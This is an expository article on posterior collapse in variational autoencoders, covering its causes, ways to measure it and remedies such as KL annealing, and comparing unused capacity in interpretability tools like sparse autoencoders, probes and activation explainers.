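# Posterior collapse and unused capacity in interpretability tools

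## What is posterior collapse, and what does unused capacity mean in an interpretability tool?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each input into a short code and models the input from that code. In posterior collapse, the best-known failure of VAEs, part or all of the code no longer depends on the input after training, and the network models the data without using that part of the code. Researchers have debated the causes and cures for about a decade.

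Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside large neural networks, can waste capacity in a similar way. A sparse autoencoder can contain thousands of units that never activate. A language model trained to describe another model's internal state can write a fluent description that depends little on that state. This unused capacity is often harmless, but sometimes it means the tool has missed something a safety auditor would want to see, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested.

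### The variational autoencoder and its loss

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the training method, which assumes that data arise in two steps. First, a hidden vector z comes from a simple fixed distribution, the prior p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Then the data point x comes from a distribution p(x | z) that depends on z. Each coordinate of z is called a latent. For pictures of handwritten digits, one latent might track the slant of the stroke and another its thickness. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai, 2022) notes that, in terms of coding theory, z can also be read as a code for x.

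The decoder is the network that computes p(x | z). Getting from a data point to its code requires the posterior p(z | x). Bayes' theorem defines it, but the formula contains an integral over every possible z that usually can't be computed. A second network, the encoder, therefore computes an approximation q(z | x). For each input, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent. The code is a random sample, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and this sample is the decoder's only input.

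Training minimises the following loss, with the expectation E taken over codes sampled from the encoder:

loss(x) = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction. It falls when the decoder assigns high probability to the original input. The second is the KL term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and equals zero only when the two coincide. With Gaussian distributions each latent adds

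½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

to the bill, which is zero exactly when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent that distinguishes between inputs has to shift its mean or narrow its spread, and both cost something. Take a latent with σ = 0.1 whose mean is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. It costs 2.31 nats per input (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so it pays for itself only if it improves reconstruction by more than that.

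The negative of this loss is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability the model assigns to the data. The gap between the two is the divergence of q(z | x) from the true posterior. Neither quantity improves merely because the code is informative. Melis, György and Blunsom (2020) explain in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* that if the decoder can model x without z, the encoder has no effect on the reconstruction term, so the loss is lowest when the encoder copies the prior.

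### Full and partial collapse

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) defines collapse as the state in which p(z | x) = p(z) for every data point. Since the posterior is proportional to p(z) times p(x | z), this holds exactly when p(x | z) is the same for every z, meaning that the decoder's output does not depend on the code. This definition concerns the model's true posterior, but practitioners mostly check the encoder's approximation because that is what they can compute. The two can differ, since an encoder restricted to too narrow a family of distributions may collapse even when the true posterior has not.

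Exact equality is also too strict a test for trained networks because they usually reach only near-equality, as *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) points out. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) instead call a latent (ε, δ)-collapsed if its KL is below ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. They set ε to 0.01 nats and δ to 0.01 and trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The share of collapsed latents ranged from zero to about 90 per cent, depending on the amount of noise in the decoder's output distribution. However, *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) argues that using the same ε for all inputs misses collapse in some regions of the data and exaggerates it in others.

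Partial collapse is more common than full collapse, in which every latent matches the prior. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) describes trained VAEs whose latents divide into active ones, passive ones that have collapsed, and mixed ones that respond only to some inputs. The division depends heavily on how many latents the designer supplies. On MNIST, a VAE with ten latents used all ten, while one with 128 used about 11 and the rest collapsed.

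### Measuring collapse

The simplest measurement is the KL of each latent, averaged over the data. It comes straight out of the loss.

The second is the count of active units, which *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) proposed. If a latent encodes anything, its mean μ should change with the input, so the paper counts a latent as active when the variance of μ across the data exceeds 0.01. In its one-layer VAE on MNIST, 19 of the 50 latents were active. Deleting the inactive latents from the paper's models changed the log-likelihood of test data by less than 0.06 nats in every case. The exact threshold hardly matters, because active and collapsed latents lie so far apart that almost any cut-off between them gives the same classification. Across 180 trained models, Clapham and colleagues found that the 0.01 threshold disagreed with their own calibrated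 criterion on fewer than 1 per cent of latents.

The third measurement is the mutual information between input and code, the amount that a sampled code reveals about which input produced it. Melis and colleagues describe the usual estimate, which is simply the average KL. That estimate runs high, as an identity shows. Write q(z) for the distribution of codes pooled over all inputs. Then

average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = mutual information + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

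A KL of zero proves that the sampled code carries no information about the input, but a large KL does not prove that it carries much. The latent in the earlier example has a KL of 2.31 nats, yet it only separates the inputs into two equal groups, so it conveys log 2, or 0.69 nats. The other 1.6 nats come from the mismatch between the prior and the latent's distribution pooled over all inputs. An encoder that assigned the same narrow Gaussian to every input would have a positive KL and convey nothing.

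A collapsed latent can still hold some information about the input. Clapham and colleagues trained a VAE with 128 latents on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, and 118 of the latents collapsed. A linear classifier given only the means of those 118 still identified the shape correctly 53.7 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. That figure comes from one trained model, but collapsed latents in their other models also held some decodable information. When the classifier was given sampled codes instead of means, its accuracy on collapsed latents fell to chance because the encoder's noise obscured the signal. Collapse therefore describes what reaches the decoder, and someone who inspects the encoder directly may find more information there.

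### Four tools for reading a network

At every layer, a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector of numbers called an activation. A feature is a property that an activation represents, such as the text being in French or the code containing a bug. The activation often represents it as a direction in the vector space. Single coordinates seldom match single features. The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as only a few features are present at once.

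A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common form. An encoder f turns an activation h into latents z = f(h), and a linear decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + Dz, where the columns of D form a dictionary of directions and b is a constant offset. The loss is

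‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

Here Ω is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets its weight. Some designs instead let only a fixed number of latents fire on each input. Either way, most latents are meant to be silent on any given input. Unused capacity includes dead latents, which never fire on a large sample of inputs, and near-dead latents, which fire far less often than average. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a silent latent does not prove that information is absent, because an SAE may spread one concept over several latents, or a specialised latent may fire in place of a broader one on some inputs.

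A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has a readable code built in: it first predicts concepts that people have named and annotated, and then a second part, the head, predicts the answer from those concepts. For example, a doctor could read the predicted tumour grade, correct it and see the recommendation change. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for training both parts together as λ times the concept error plus the error on the answer. The concepts go unused when the answer barely depends on them, which can happen if the design includes a side channel, a path from input to answer that bypasses the concepts.

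A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and converts it into a probability. A probe's unused capacity is the information about the property that the activation contains but the probe does not use. The classifiers that Clapham and colleagues ran on VAE codes are probes in this sense. Some of the VAEs were trained on photographs of toys and also received a class label as input. On the codes from these VAEs, probes scored 20.7 percentage points lower at the original scale than when every latent was rescaled to equal variance, although both versions contained the same information. Low-variance latents require large weights, which the probes' training penalised. When the experimenters relaxed that penalty, the gap shrank to 0.4 points.

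An activation explainer is a language model trained to describe an activation, or answer questions about it, in text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two models. A verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the text alone. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than the average activation. Their trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers also point out a different risk for explainers that answer questions. If asked whether a model took its user for a Russian speaker, such an explainer could guess a plausible answer from the question alone. The activation would then be unused capacity, because it would have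 no effect on the output.

### Surplus, neglected and misfilled capacity

Capacity is *surplus* when it is unused because nothing is left to encode. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, sort posterior collapse into five types and count one as desirable. In that type, latents that aren't needed for good reconstruction settle at the prior, and the others carry the signal. The 128-latent VAE on MNIST seems to fit this type. An SAE whose dictionary has more entries than the data have features would also contain surplus dead latents, which would not be a concern.

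Capacity is *neglected* when it goes unused even though there is still information it could encode. The other four types of posterior collapse in Dai and colleagues' list belong here. In most of them, the reconstructions are visibly poor. But a model with a powerful decoder can assign high probability to the data even when its code carries no information about the input, so a good overall score doesn't show that the code is being used.

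Neither counting active latents nor deleting one can distinguish a latent that had nothing useful left to encode from one that training left idle anyway. Deletion shows only that the trained decoder doesn't use the latent. Evidence has to come from outside the code, for instance from another model trained on the same data. Burda and colleagues retrained their 50-latent architecture with a tighter bound on the likelihood, averaging over 50 sampled codes per input. The number of active latents rose from 19 to 25, and the fit to test data improved by about two nats. This suggests that at least a few of the 31 idle latents in the original model could have encoded something useful. For an SAE, the corresponding evidence comes from the reconstruction error and from separate tests for features that an auditor already knows to look for. A dead latent matters for safety only if the rest of the dictionary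 misses something relevant.

*Misfilled* capacity encodes the wrong content. In CBMs this is called leakage, where a predicted concept value contains information beyond what the named concept means. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, so training can encode that information in the value labelled "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the hidden information about metastasis. Parisini and colleagues also produced leakage in a toy task where the answer was "concept 1 or concept 2". With weak supervision of the concepts, the values learned for concept 1 resembled the answer more than they resembled concept 1.

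Measures of whether the code is used don't detect this problem, because the code is in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in early training runs without their usual warm start on text summaries. Some explanations became garbled even as the FVE rose, because the reconstructor could use strings that no human could read.

### How far the comparison holds

The analogy with the VAE is loose in several places. An SAE has no prior and no KL term, so "the posterior equals the prior" has no literal counterpart. Similar collapse can occur without a prior, however. Clapham and colleagues trained autoencoders with no prior and no sampling, penalising only the volume that the codes occupied, and 35 of 45 runs split into active and collapsed latents much as VAEs do. Their penalty differs from a sparsity penalty, though, and they did not test SAEs. An ordinary probe has no code of its own; it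 reads a vector that another network produced for other purposes. The reconstructing explainer has a code, a decoder and a KL penalty, but that penalty helps keep the text readable and does not pull the code towards an uninformative state.

| Tool | Code | Decoder | Pressure against using the code | What would count as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Sampled latents | Network that models the input from the sample | KL term, above all when the decoder can manage alone | Encoder's distribution equals the prior for every input, in some or all latents |
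| SAE | Latents that fire | Linear sum of dictionary directions | Sparsity penalty or a cap on firing latents; no prior | Latents that never fire on a large sample |
| CBM | Predicted concept values | Head that predicts the answer | A side channel, if the design has one | The answer stays the same when a person changes the concepts |
| Probe | None of its own; the activation stands in | The classifier itself | Penalty on large weights; label patterns that suffice without the activation | The same answer for every activation |
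| Explainer that reconstructs | The text | Reconstructor | Limited text length; penalty that favours readable text | Text that does not vary with the activation, and FVE near 0 |
| Explainer that answers questions | None of its own; the inserted activation stands in | The answering language model | Clues in the question and the model's general knowledge | The same answer after a swap of activations |

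## Why do variational autoencoders stop using their latents?

Researchers have offered five main explanations for posterior collapse, which attribute it to the loss, the model, the data or the training procedure. More than one can apply to the same network. The easiest to check is a calculation for a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder.

### The noise threshold

For continuous data, the decoder usually outputs a prediction for x. A separate number, the noise variance, sets how widely the model expects the data to scatter around that prediction. Lucas and colleagues worked out when a linear decoder uses a latent and when it doesn't. Choose coordinates for the data that are uncorrelated (its principal components), and each one becomes a separate problem. Suppose one coordinate x has mean 0 and variance v, and the decoder models it as

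x = wz + noise, where the noise has variance s.

Since z has variance 1 under the prior, the model gives x a variance of w² + s. The likelihood is highest when this equals the data's variance v, which requires w² = v − s. If v is smaller than s, no real number w satisfies that equation, and the best choice is w = 0, which makes the decoder's output independent of z. So the model uses a latent only if the data's variance along its direction exceeds the decoder's noise variance.

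The cost of a latent that clears the threshold follows from Bayes' theorem. The posterior for z has variance s/v and mean wx/v, and the square of that mean averages 1 − s/v over the data. Put both into the KL formula, ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). The first two terms add up to 1 and cancel the final −1, which leaves

average KL = ½ log(v/s).

However, the latent also lowers the reconstruction term by (v − s)/2s. The results below use a noise variance of 0.5 and three directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.25.

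| Variance of the data (v) | w² | Encoder's variance | KL cost (nats) | Reconstruction saving (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 1.04 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 (the prior's) | 0 | 0 |

The third direction is real structure in the data, and the model treats it as noise.

Before this result, most papers had attributed collapse to the KL term. The linear case shows that the KL term can't fully explain it. In a linear VAE, the encoder can match the true posterior exactly, and Lucas and colleagues proved that the VAE loss adds no bad local minima to those of the exact likelihood. They also computed the exact likelihood of 1,000 MNIST digits, with the noise fixed at the value that suits 50 latents. Adding latents improved the likelihood at first, but adding more than 200 made it worse, so a model fitted without any approximation would have left the extra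 latents unused.

One possible fix is to learn the noise variance s along with the model's other parameters. In the linear model, s then settles at the average variance of the directions that have no latent. With two latents and the variances above, s falls to 0.25 and both latents stay in use.

Deep networks follow the linear theory only partly. In their MNIST experiments, Lucas and colleagues saw the share of collapsed latents fall from about 90 per cent with the noise variance fixed at 10 to 27 per cent at 1, 3 per cent at 0.1 and zero at 0.001. But a full set of active latents doesn't show that a model is good. The model with no collapsed latents was the worst of these four, even after the researchers reset each model's noise variance to the best value for its finished network. Its lower bound on the log-likelihood was −1,745, against −1,018 for the model trained with a noise variance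 of 1.

When they learned the noise instead, it ended between 1.2 and 1.3 from all three starting values. Yet 74 per cent of the latents collapsed when the noise started at 10, 48 per cent when it started at 1, and 27 per cent when it started at 0.001. Networks with nearly the same final noise should have nearly the same number of latents above the threshold, so the path of training must account for the difference.

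### How the KL weight moves the threshold

Many VAEs multiply the KL term by a weight, β. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) solves the linear case with this weight. The model uses a latent if v > βs, and the latent's KL becomes ½ log(v/βs). Raising β therefore affects which latents survive in the same way as raising the noise variance, s. In the example, β = 4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 2. Only the direction with variance 4 survives, and its KL drops from 1.04 to 0.35 nats. At β = 8, all the latents collapse.

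Wang and Ziyin show that the threshold for collapse doesn't change when the encoder's spread is fixed at the prior's value, so the KL term's penalty on μ² must be responsible rather than its penalty on the spread. Changing the prior's variance has no effect either. They add that partial collapse can be useful, because dropping weak directions removes noise from the data.

They reject the claim that learning the noise variance cures collapse. They show that a VAE with a learned noise variance is safe from complete collapse on every dataset only if β is below 1, and the ordinary VAE has β equal to 1. For example, if the data have the same variance in every direction, then at β = 1 the learned noise variance equals that variance, no direction has more variance than the noise, and all the latents collapse. But the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a linear Gaussian model gains nothing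 from encoding such data, so the unused capacity is surplus in the sense used earlier.

In October 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extended the threshold to nonlinear networks. Their method was to ask whether a small step away from the collapsed state lowers the loss. The one-dimensional version is short. Let the decoder output wz and the encoder's mean be mx, with w and m both close to zero. Compared with full collapse, the average loss changes by

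w²/2s − vwm/s + βvm²/2.

The first term is positive because the decoder now passes the randomness of z into its output. The last term is the KL penalty. Only the middle term can lower the loss, and it is zero if either w or m is zero, so the loss falls only if the encoder puts information in z and the decoder uses it. With the best choice of m, the total is (w²/2s)(1 − v/βs), which is negative only when v exceeds βs. When v is below βs, every small step away from the collapsed state raises the loss, so that state is stable.

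With many dimensions, collapse is complete when βs exceeds the largest variance along any principal component. Li and colleagues allowed small changes of any shape to the encoder and decoder, and found that the nonlinear parts of these changes gave the same condition as the linear parts. They then trained networks on three datasets. The predicted thresholds were 1 for synthetic Gaussian data, 23.78 for shrunken greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, and 22.15 for the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. For Fashion-MNIST, they used a convolutional network and varied β instead of the noise. In each case, the KL fell to zero near the predicted threshold.

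They call this a phase transition because the KL falls continuously to zero and its slope then changes abruptly. In the linear formula, the KL is ½ log(v/s) until s reaches v, where its slope jumps from −1/(2v) to zero. The measured kink is fainter. On the synthetic data, the curve they fitted has a slope of only −0.1 at the threshold, where the formula gives −0.5 for a single latent. The evidence supports the location of the threshold better than the abrupt change in slope.

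The proof assumes Gaussian data and a Gaussian decoder, and it considers only small steps. It shows when a collapsed network will stay collapsed, but not whether a much better solution exists further away.

### A rare feature below the threshold

A linear VAE can drop features that are rare but large. For example, a feature that is 0 on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and 10 on the remaining one has a variance of about 0.001 × 10², or 0.1. If the noise variance is 0.5, the model drops this feature, even though it is 14 noise standard deviations above zero on the inputs where it appears. The threshold for keeping a feature depends only on its variance, so the model drops a strong, rare signal just as it would a weak, common one with the same variance.

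A nonlinear VAE could do better. Its encoder could output the prior when the feature is absent, and a Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 0.3 when it is present. Its decoder could output 10 if z is above 5 and 0 otherwise. Encoding the feature then adds about 19 nats of KL divergence on one input in 1,000, an average of 0.019 per input. It reduces the reconstruction loss by about 100 nats on the same inputs, an average of 0.1. The reduction is about five times the increase, so the loss favours encoding the feature.

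Training may still never find this solution. The small-step calculation depends only on the variance v, so from the collapsed state every small step towards encoding the feature raises the loss. Learning the noise variance helps only if the model has enough latents. In a linear model with directions of variance 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.1 but only three latents, the rare feature is left out, and the learned noise variance equals that feature's variance, 0.1.

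The usual measurements could also miss the latent if training did find it. Its mean μ has a variance of 0.036 across the data, above the cut-off of 0.01 for an active unit. If the feature appeared on one input in 10,000, the variance would be 0.0036, and the count would list a working latent as inactive. (Sparse autoencoders charge for latents differently, so rarity affects them in a different way.)

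### A decoder that can model the data alone

The noise threshold explains little about collapse in text VAEs, because their decoders output probabilities for words and have no noise variance. Yet text VAEs collapse more readily than most. Their decoders are typically autoregressive, so they predict each word from the words before it as well as from z. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) points out that any distribution over sequences can be written as a chain of such predictions. A flexible enough autoregressive network can therefore represent the data perfectly without using z. *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs* (2019) notes that researchers had met this failure repeatedly and given it different names, including "information preference".

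That a decoder can do without the code doesn't yet explain why training would leave the code empty. The explanation comes from data compression. A VAE can compress a data point by a scheme called bits-back coding, which *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) sets out step by step. The sender already has some other bits to transmit and uses them as the source of randomness for drawing z from q(z | x). The sender then encodes x with p(x | z) and z with p(z). The receiver recovers z and x, works out q(z | x), and converts z back into the bits that selected it. Those bits were going to be sent anyway, so they count as a refund. The average net length is

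−E[log p(x | z)] − E[log p(z)] + E[log q(z | x)],

which is the VAE loss exactly. Training a VAE therefore minimises the length of a message.

A bits-back message exceeds the shortest length the model permits, −log p(x), by the encoder's divergence from the true posterior, as Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding*. If the decoder alone already reaches the best possible p(x), using the latent code can't shorten the message, and any mismatch between encoder and posterior makes it longer. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* concludes that a VAE will use its code only when the two-part message is efficient.

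If texts cover two equally common topics and a few words are enough to reveal which, a strong decoder without a code loses log 2, or 0.69 nats, by having to infer the topic from the text. A code that gave the topic in advance would remove exactly that loss. But encoding the topic in the two-valued Gaussian latent from the earlier example adds 2.31 nats, so using the latent would raise the total loss by 1.62 nats per text. A wider spread would shrink the excess, though never to zero, because two separate Gaussians don't add up to the single Gaussian of the prior.

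With a perfect encoder there would be no excess, and a model that uses its latents could have the same loss as one that ignores them. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) builds its analysis on this case. Call the average KL the rate R and the reconstruction term the distortion D. The loss is D + R, so raising R by 10 nats and lowering D by 10 nats leaves it unchanged. If H is the entropy of the data, the mutual information between input and code lies between H − D and R. Given unlimited capacity, the lowest possible loss is H, and models can reach it with any code from an empty one, where R = 0, to one that carries everything about the input, so the loss can't distinguish between them.

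This explanation and the noise threshold cover different cases. Collapse doesn't require a strong decoder, since it also happens with a linear decoder, which is about as weak as a decoder can be. A strong decoder can leave the code empty even when the data have a lot of structure. If the coding argument fully explained collapse on text, getting a model to use its code should never improve the fit.

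### An encoder that lags behind

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) tested roughly this in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*. They started from the loss written as −log p(x) plus the encoder's divergence from the true posterior. At the start of training, neither the encoder's distribution nor the true posterior depends on the input. As the decoder begins to use z, the likelihood term pulls the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder's distribution doesn't follow, the divergence grows. Training can reduce it either by moving the encoder's distribution towards the true posterior or by making the decoder stop using z, which returns the true posterior to the prior. The second outcome is posterior collapse, and once both distributions equal the prior, the gradients no longer move the model out of it.

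To see whether this happens, they trained a VAE with a single latent on artificial sequences of ten words. The encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. At several stages of training, they plotted the mean of the true posterior against the encoder's mean for 500 sequences. All the points began at the origin, then spread out along the axis of the true posterior while the encoder's means stayed near zero. By the end of training, the points had returned to the origin, which means the decoder had started to use the latent and later stopped.

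Their remedy is to train the encoder almost to convergence, usually for 30 to 100 updates, before each decoder update. They stop these extra updates when the mutual information between input and code no longer rises, normally within five epochs, and then train as usual. The loss function stays the same throughout, so the experiment tests only the change in training procedure. They ran it on two text collections, Yahoo and Yelp, and on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. All the models had 32 latents. The table gives the negative log-likelihood in nats, where lower is better.

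| Dataset | Decoder trained without a code | Ordinary VAE | VAE with extra encoder updates | KL, ordinary → extra updates | Active latents, ordinary → extra updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 328.0 | 329.0 | 328.2 | 0.0 → 5.6 | 0 → 8.0 |
| Yelp | 358.1 | 358.3 | 356.9 | 0.0 → 3.4 | 0 → 7.4 |
| Omniglot | 89.73 | 89.41 | 89.05 | 1.51 → 2.51 | 3.0 → 5.6 |

On Yahoo, the VAE that uses its code fits the data about as well as the decoder with no code, much as Alemi and colleagues' analysis would suggest. On Yelp and Omniglot it fits slightly better, by 1.2 and 0.7 nats. The Yelp gain is modest, since the figure for the decoder without a code varied by 0.6 nats between runs. Still, every dataset had a solution that used more of the code and fitted better than the one ordinary training found, so at least some of the unused capacity could have improved the fit.

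The effect also grew with the number of extra encoder updates, as it should if lag is the cause. In single runs on Yelp, 10 encoder updates per decoder update gave a KL of 1.1 nats, 30 gave 3.6 and 50 gave 4.2. Training took two to four times as long as for an ordinary VAE.

Lag can't explain every case. Lucas and colleagues object that collapse occurs in the linear model even when the encoder matches the posterior exactly. In the text experiments, about 24 of the 32 latents stayed inactive after the encoder had caught up. Those latents may have been surplus, or something else may have kept them inactive.

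### Bad local minima in deep networks

Dai and colleagues concentrate on the fifth type of collapse in their list, in which training gets stuck before reaching a better solution. This can't happen in a linear VAE that learns its noise variance. Wang and Ziyin proved that even with a fixed noise variance, the fully collapsed state is either the best solution or a saddle point, from which some small step lowers the loss.

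Dai and colleagues showed that this guarantee can fail after a slight change to the linear decoder. They made the decoder output zero until its input exceeds a small cut-off α. For any α above zero, some datasets give this VAE both a solution that reconstructs the data perfectly and a fully collapsed solution that is a local minimum. Their proof needs only two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and one latent, z. When the decoder's weight w is small, wz rarely exceeds the cut-off, so the decoder's first steps towards using the latent barely improve reconstruction, while the encoder's first steps immediately increase the KL term. The collapsed solution remains a local minimum even when the noise variance is learned.

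An artificial cut-off proves that such minima exist, but reveals little about ordinary networks. For those, Dai and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with a plain autoencoder, which has no KL term and no sampling. When such a network is very deep, training often leaves it with a large reconstruction error. A VAE of the same design reconstructs no better, because it must also minimize the KL term. Its best noise variance equals its average squared error, so that variance must be large too. Dai and colleagues also prove that above some finite noise variance, complete collapse gives the lower loss. This is the same noise threshold as before, but here the noise is high because training failed.

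In experiments on Fashion-MNIST, the reconstruction error of fully connected networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers first fell with depth and then rose, with or without the KL term. Overfitting can't explain the rise, because the error was measured on the training data. Lack of capacity can't either, because a deeper network could have imitated a shallower one. Convolutional networks showed the same pattern, as did sufficiently deep networks with skip connections (shortcuts past some layers, which usually make deep networks easier to train). On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, deeper VAEs had larger errors and more latents with an encoder standard deviation near 1, the prior's value.

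The last step in the chain has the least support, because error and collapse rose together with depth, but the experiments didn't vary the error alone and measure the effect on the latents. The explanation does fit the puzzling result in Lucas and colleagues' MNIST runs, where the starting value of a learned noise variance changed how many latents collapsed. If it is right, reducing the KL weight early in training will often fail to prevent collapse in very deep networks, because a network that can't reconstruct well without any KL term won't do so with a smaller one.

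### Decoders that treat all codes alike

The last explanation is the most general. The true posterior equals the prior exactly when p(x | z) is the same for every z. Statisticians call such a latent non-identifiable because no amount of data could reveal its value. Wang and colleagues argue that collapse is therefore a property of the model and the data, and that it can occur without neural networks or approximate inference.

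They illustrate this with a VAE whose latent assigns each data point to one of two clusters. Suppose the data really do form two clusters, and the rest of the decoder is flexible enough to model any distribution. In one best-fitting solution, each setting of the latent produces a different cluster, so the latent identifies the cluster. In another, both settings produce the whole two-cluster distribution, so the latent conveys nothing, though the likelihood is equally high. This is the simplest form of the tie that Alemi and colleagues described. If the data form only one cluster, the latent collapses even at the best solution that resembles the truth, but no information is lost.

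To rule out the encoder as a cause, Wang and colleagues also fitted a linear model with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses no encoder. As they raised the noise, the likelihood became flatter as a function of z, and at a noise standard deviation of 1.5 the posterior was indistinguishable from the prior.

Their theorem describes the collapsed state precisely, but many parameter settings avoid that state, and the theorem doesn't explain why training ends up in it. It also applies only to the exact posterior. In the middle stage of He and colleagues' experiment, the true posterior depended on the input but the encoder's distribution didn't, so collapse was already under way, but applying the theorem would not have revealed it.

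Wang and colleagues built decoders that are guaranteed to give a different output distribution for every code, which makes exact collapse of the true posterior impossible. In a nine-layer model of Fashion-MNIST, all the latents were active, compared with 10 per cent in an ordinary VAE, and the log-likelihood improved from −258.8 to −242.3. On Yahoo text, the active share rose from zero to 80 per cent, but the log-likelihood barely changed, from −519.7 to −519.5. On Yelp, more latents were active than with He and colleagues' method (70 against 20 per cent), but the log-likelihood was worse (−634.2 against −631.0). Different codes can still give nearly identical output distributions, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that a latent carries much information or that the information helps. The decoder also takes considerably more computation to train.

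### Locating the fault

The five explanations apply under different conditions, so the right remedy depends on which one holds for a given network. The checks below follow from the arguments and experiments above.

| Explanation | Where the fault lies | What to check | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise threshold | The loss, whose settings are too strict for the data | Whether the variance along each principal component exceeds βs | The noise variance or the KL weight |
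| Strong decoder | The model, together with a loss that doesn't reward use of the code | Whether the same decoder fits as well when trained without a code | The decoder's strength, or a loss that leaves some KL free of charge |
| Lagging encoder | The optimiser | Whether training the encoder alone, early on, raises the KL | The balance between encoder and decoder updates |
| Bad local minima | The optimiser, in architectures that are hard to train | Whether the same network reconstructs well as a plain autoencoder | The architecture or its initialisation |
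| Non-identifiability | The model and the data | Whether the decoder's output changes with z | A decoder that gives different outputs for different codes |

After full collapse, two of these checks can no longer identify the cause. Training the encoder further changes nothing, even if lag was the original cause, because the true posterior now equals the prior too. Every fully collapsed model also fails the check for non-identifiability, whatever led to the collapse. Comparing the data's variance with the noise is possible before training starts, but only for decoders that have a noise variance, which most text models lack.

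## Which remedies for posterior collapse work, and what do they cost?

Once a model has fully collapsed, it is often too late to find the cause, so researchers have mostly compared remedies by their results. A good remedy makes the code carry more information without making the model fit new data worse, but these goals often conflict. For text, papers usually report fit as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. Much of the evidence comes from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. Perplexities from different papers aren't comparable, because researchers prepare the text and estimate the likelihood in different ways.

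### Raising the KL weight gradually

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that nearly every ordinary training run of a text VAE ended with a KL of zero. They attributed this to early training, when the decoder learns to predict each word from the previous words before it learns to use a noisy code. After that, hardly any gradient reaches the encoder. Their remedy, KL annealing, multiplies the KL term by a weight that starts at 0 and rises to 1, so the model begins as something close to a plain autoencoder and ends with the true VAE loss. In their runs, the KL rose sharply while the weight was small, dropped as the weight increased, and then slowly recovered.

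This may not last. A small weight β lowers the noise threshold βs, so more latents clear it, but the threshold returns to its old value once β reaches 1. Annealing can therefore help only when the final loss has a good solution that uses the code and ordinary training misses it. In *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs*, Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) tried a wide range of schedules on CIFAR-10 photographs with a strong decoder, and the KL collapsed each time as the weight approached 1. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) warns that annealing usually fails on text too, unless the designer also weakens the decoder or stops training early.

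Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, repeat the process several times. In their account, information can reach the decoder's output through the code or through the previous words. If the codes are poor when the decoder starts learning, it comes to rely on the words alone. Each new cycle reopens the path through the code, with better codes than in the cycle before. With the default settings, a run of 40,000 updates has four cycles of 10,000. The weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of each cycle and stays at 1 for the second half.

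On the Penn Treebank, the KL was 1.96 nats with cyclical annealing and 0.91 with a single annealing run. The reconstruction loss fell by 1.22 nats, but the higher KL offset most of that gain, so the total loss fell by only 0.17. The effect was larger in a model of telephone conversations, where the KL rose from 0.27 to 4.10. When five replies to a remark about universities were generated with each model, the one trained with a single annealing run produced versions of "i'm not sure" every time, while the one trained with cyclical annealing gave varied answers. The cyclical schedule adds almost no computation.

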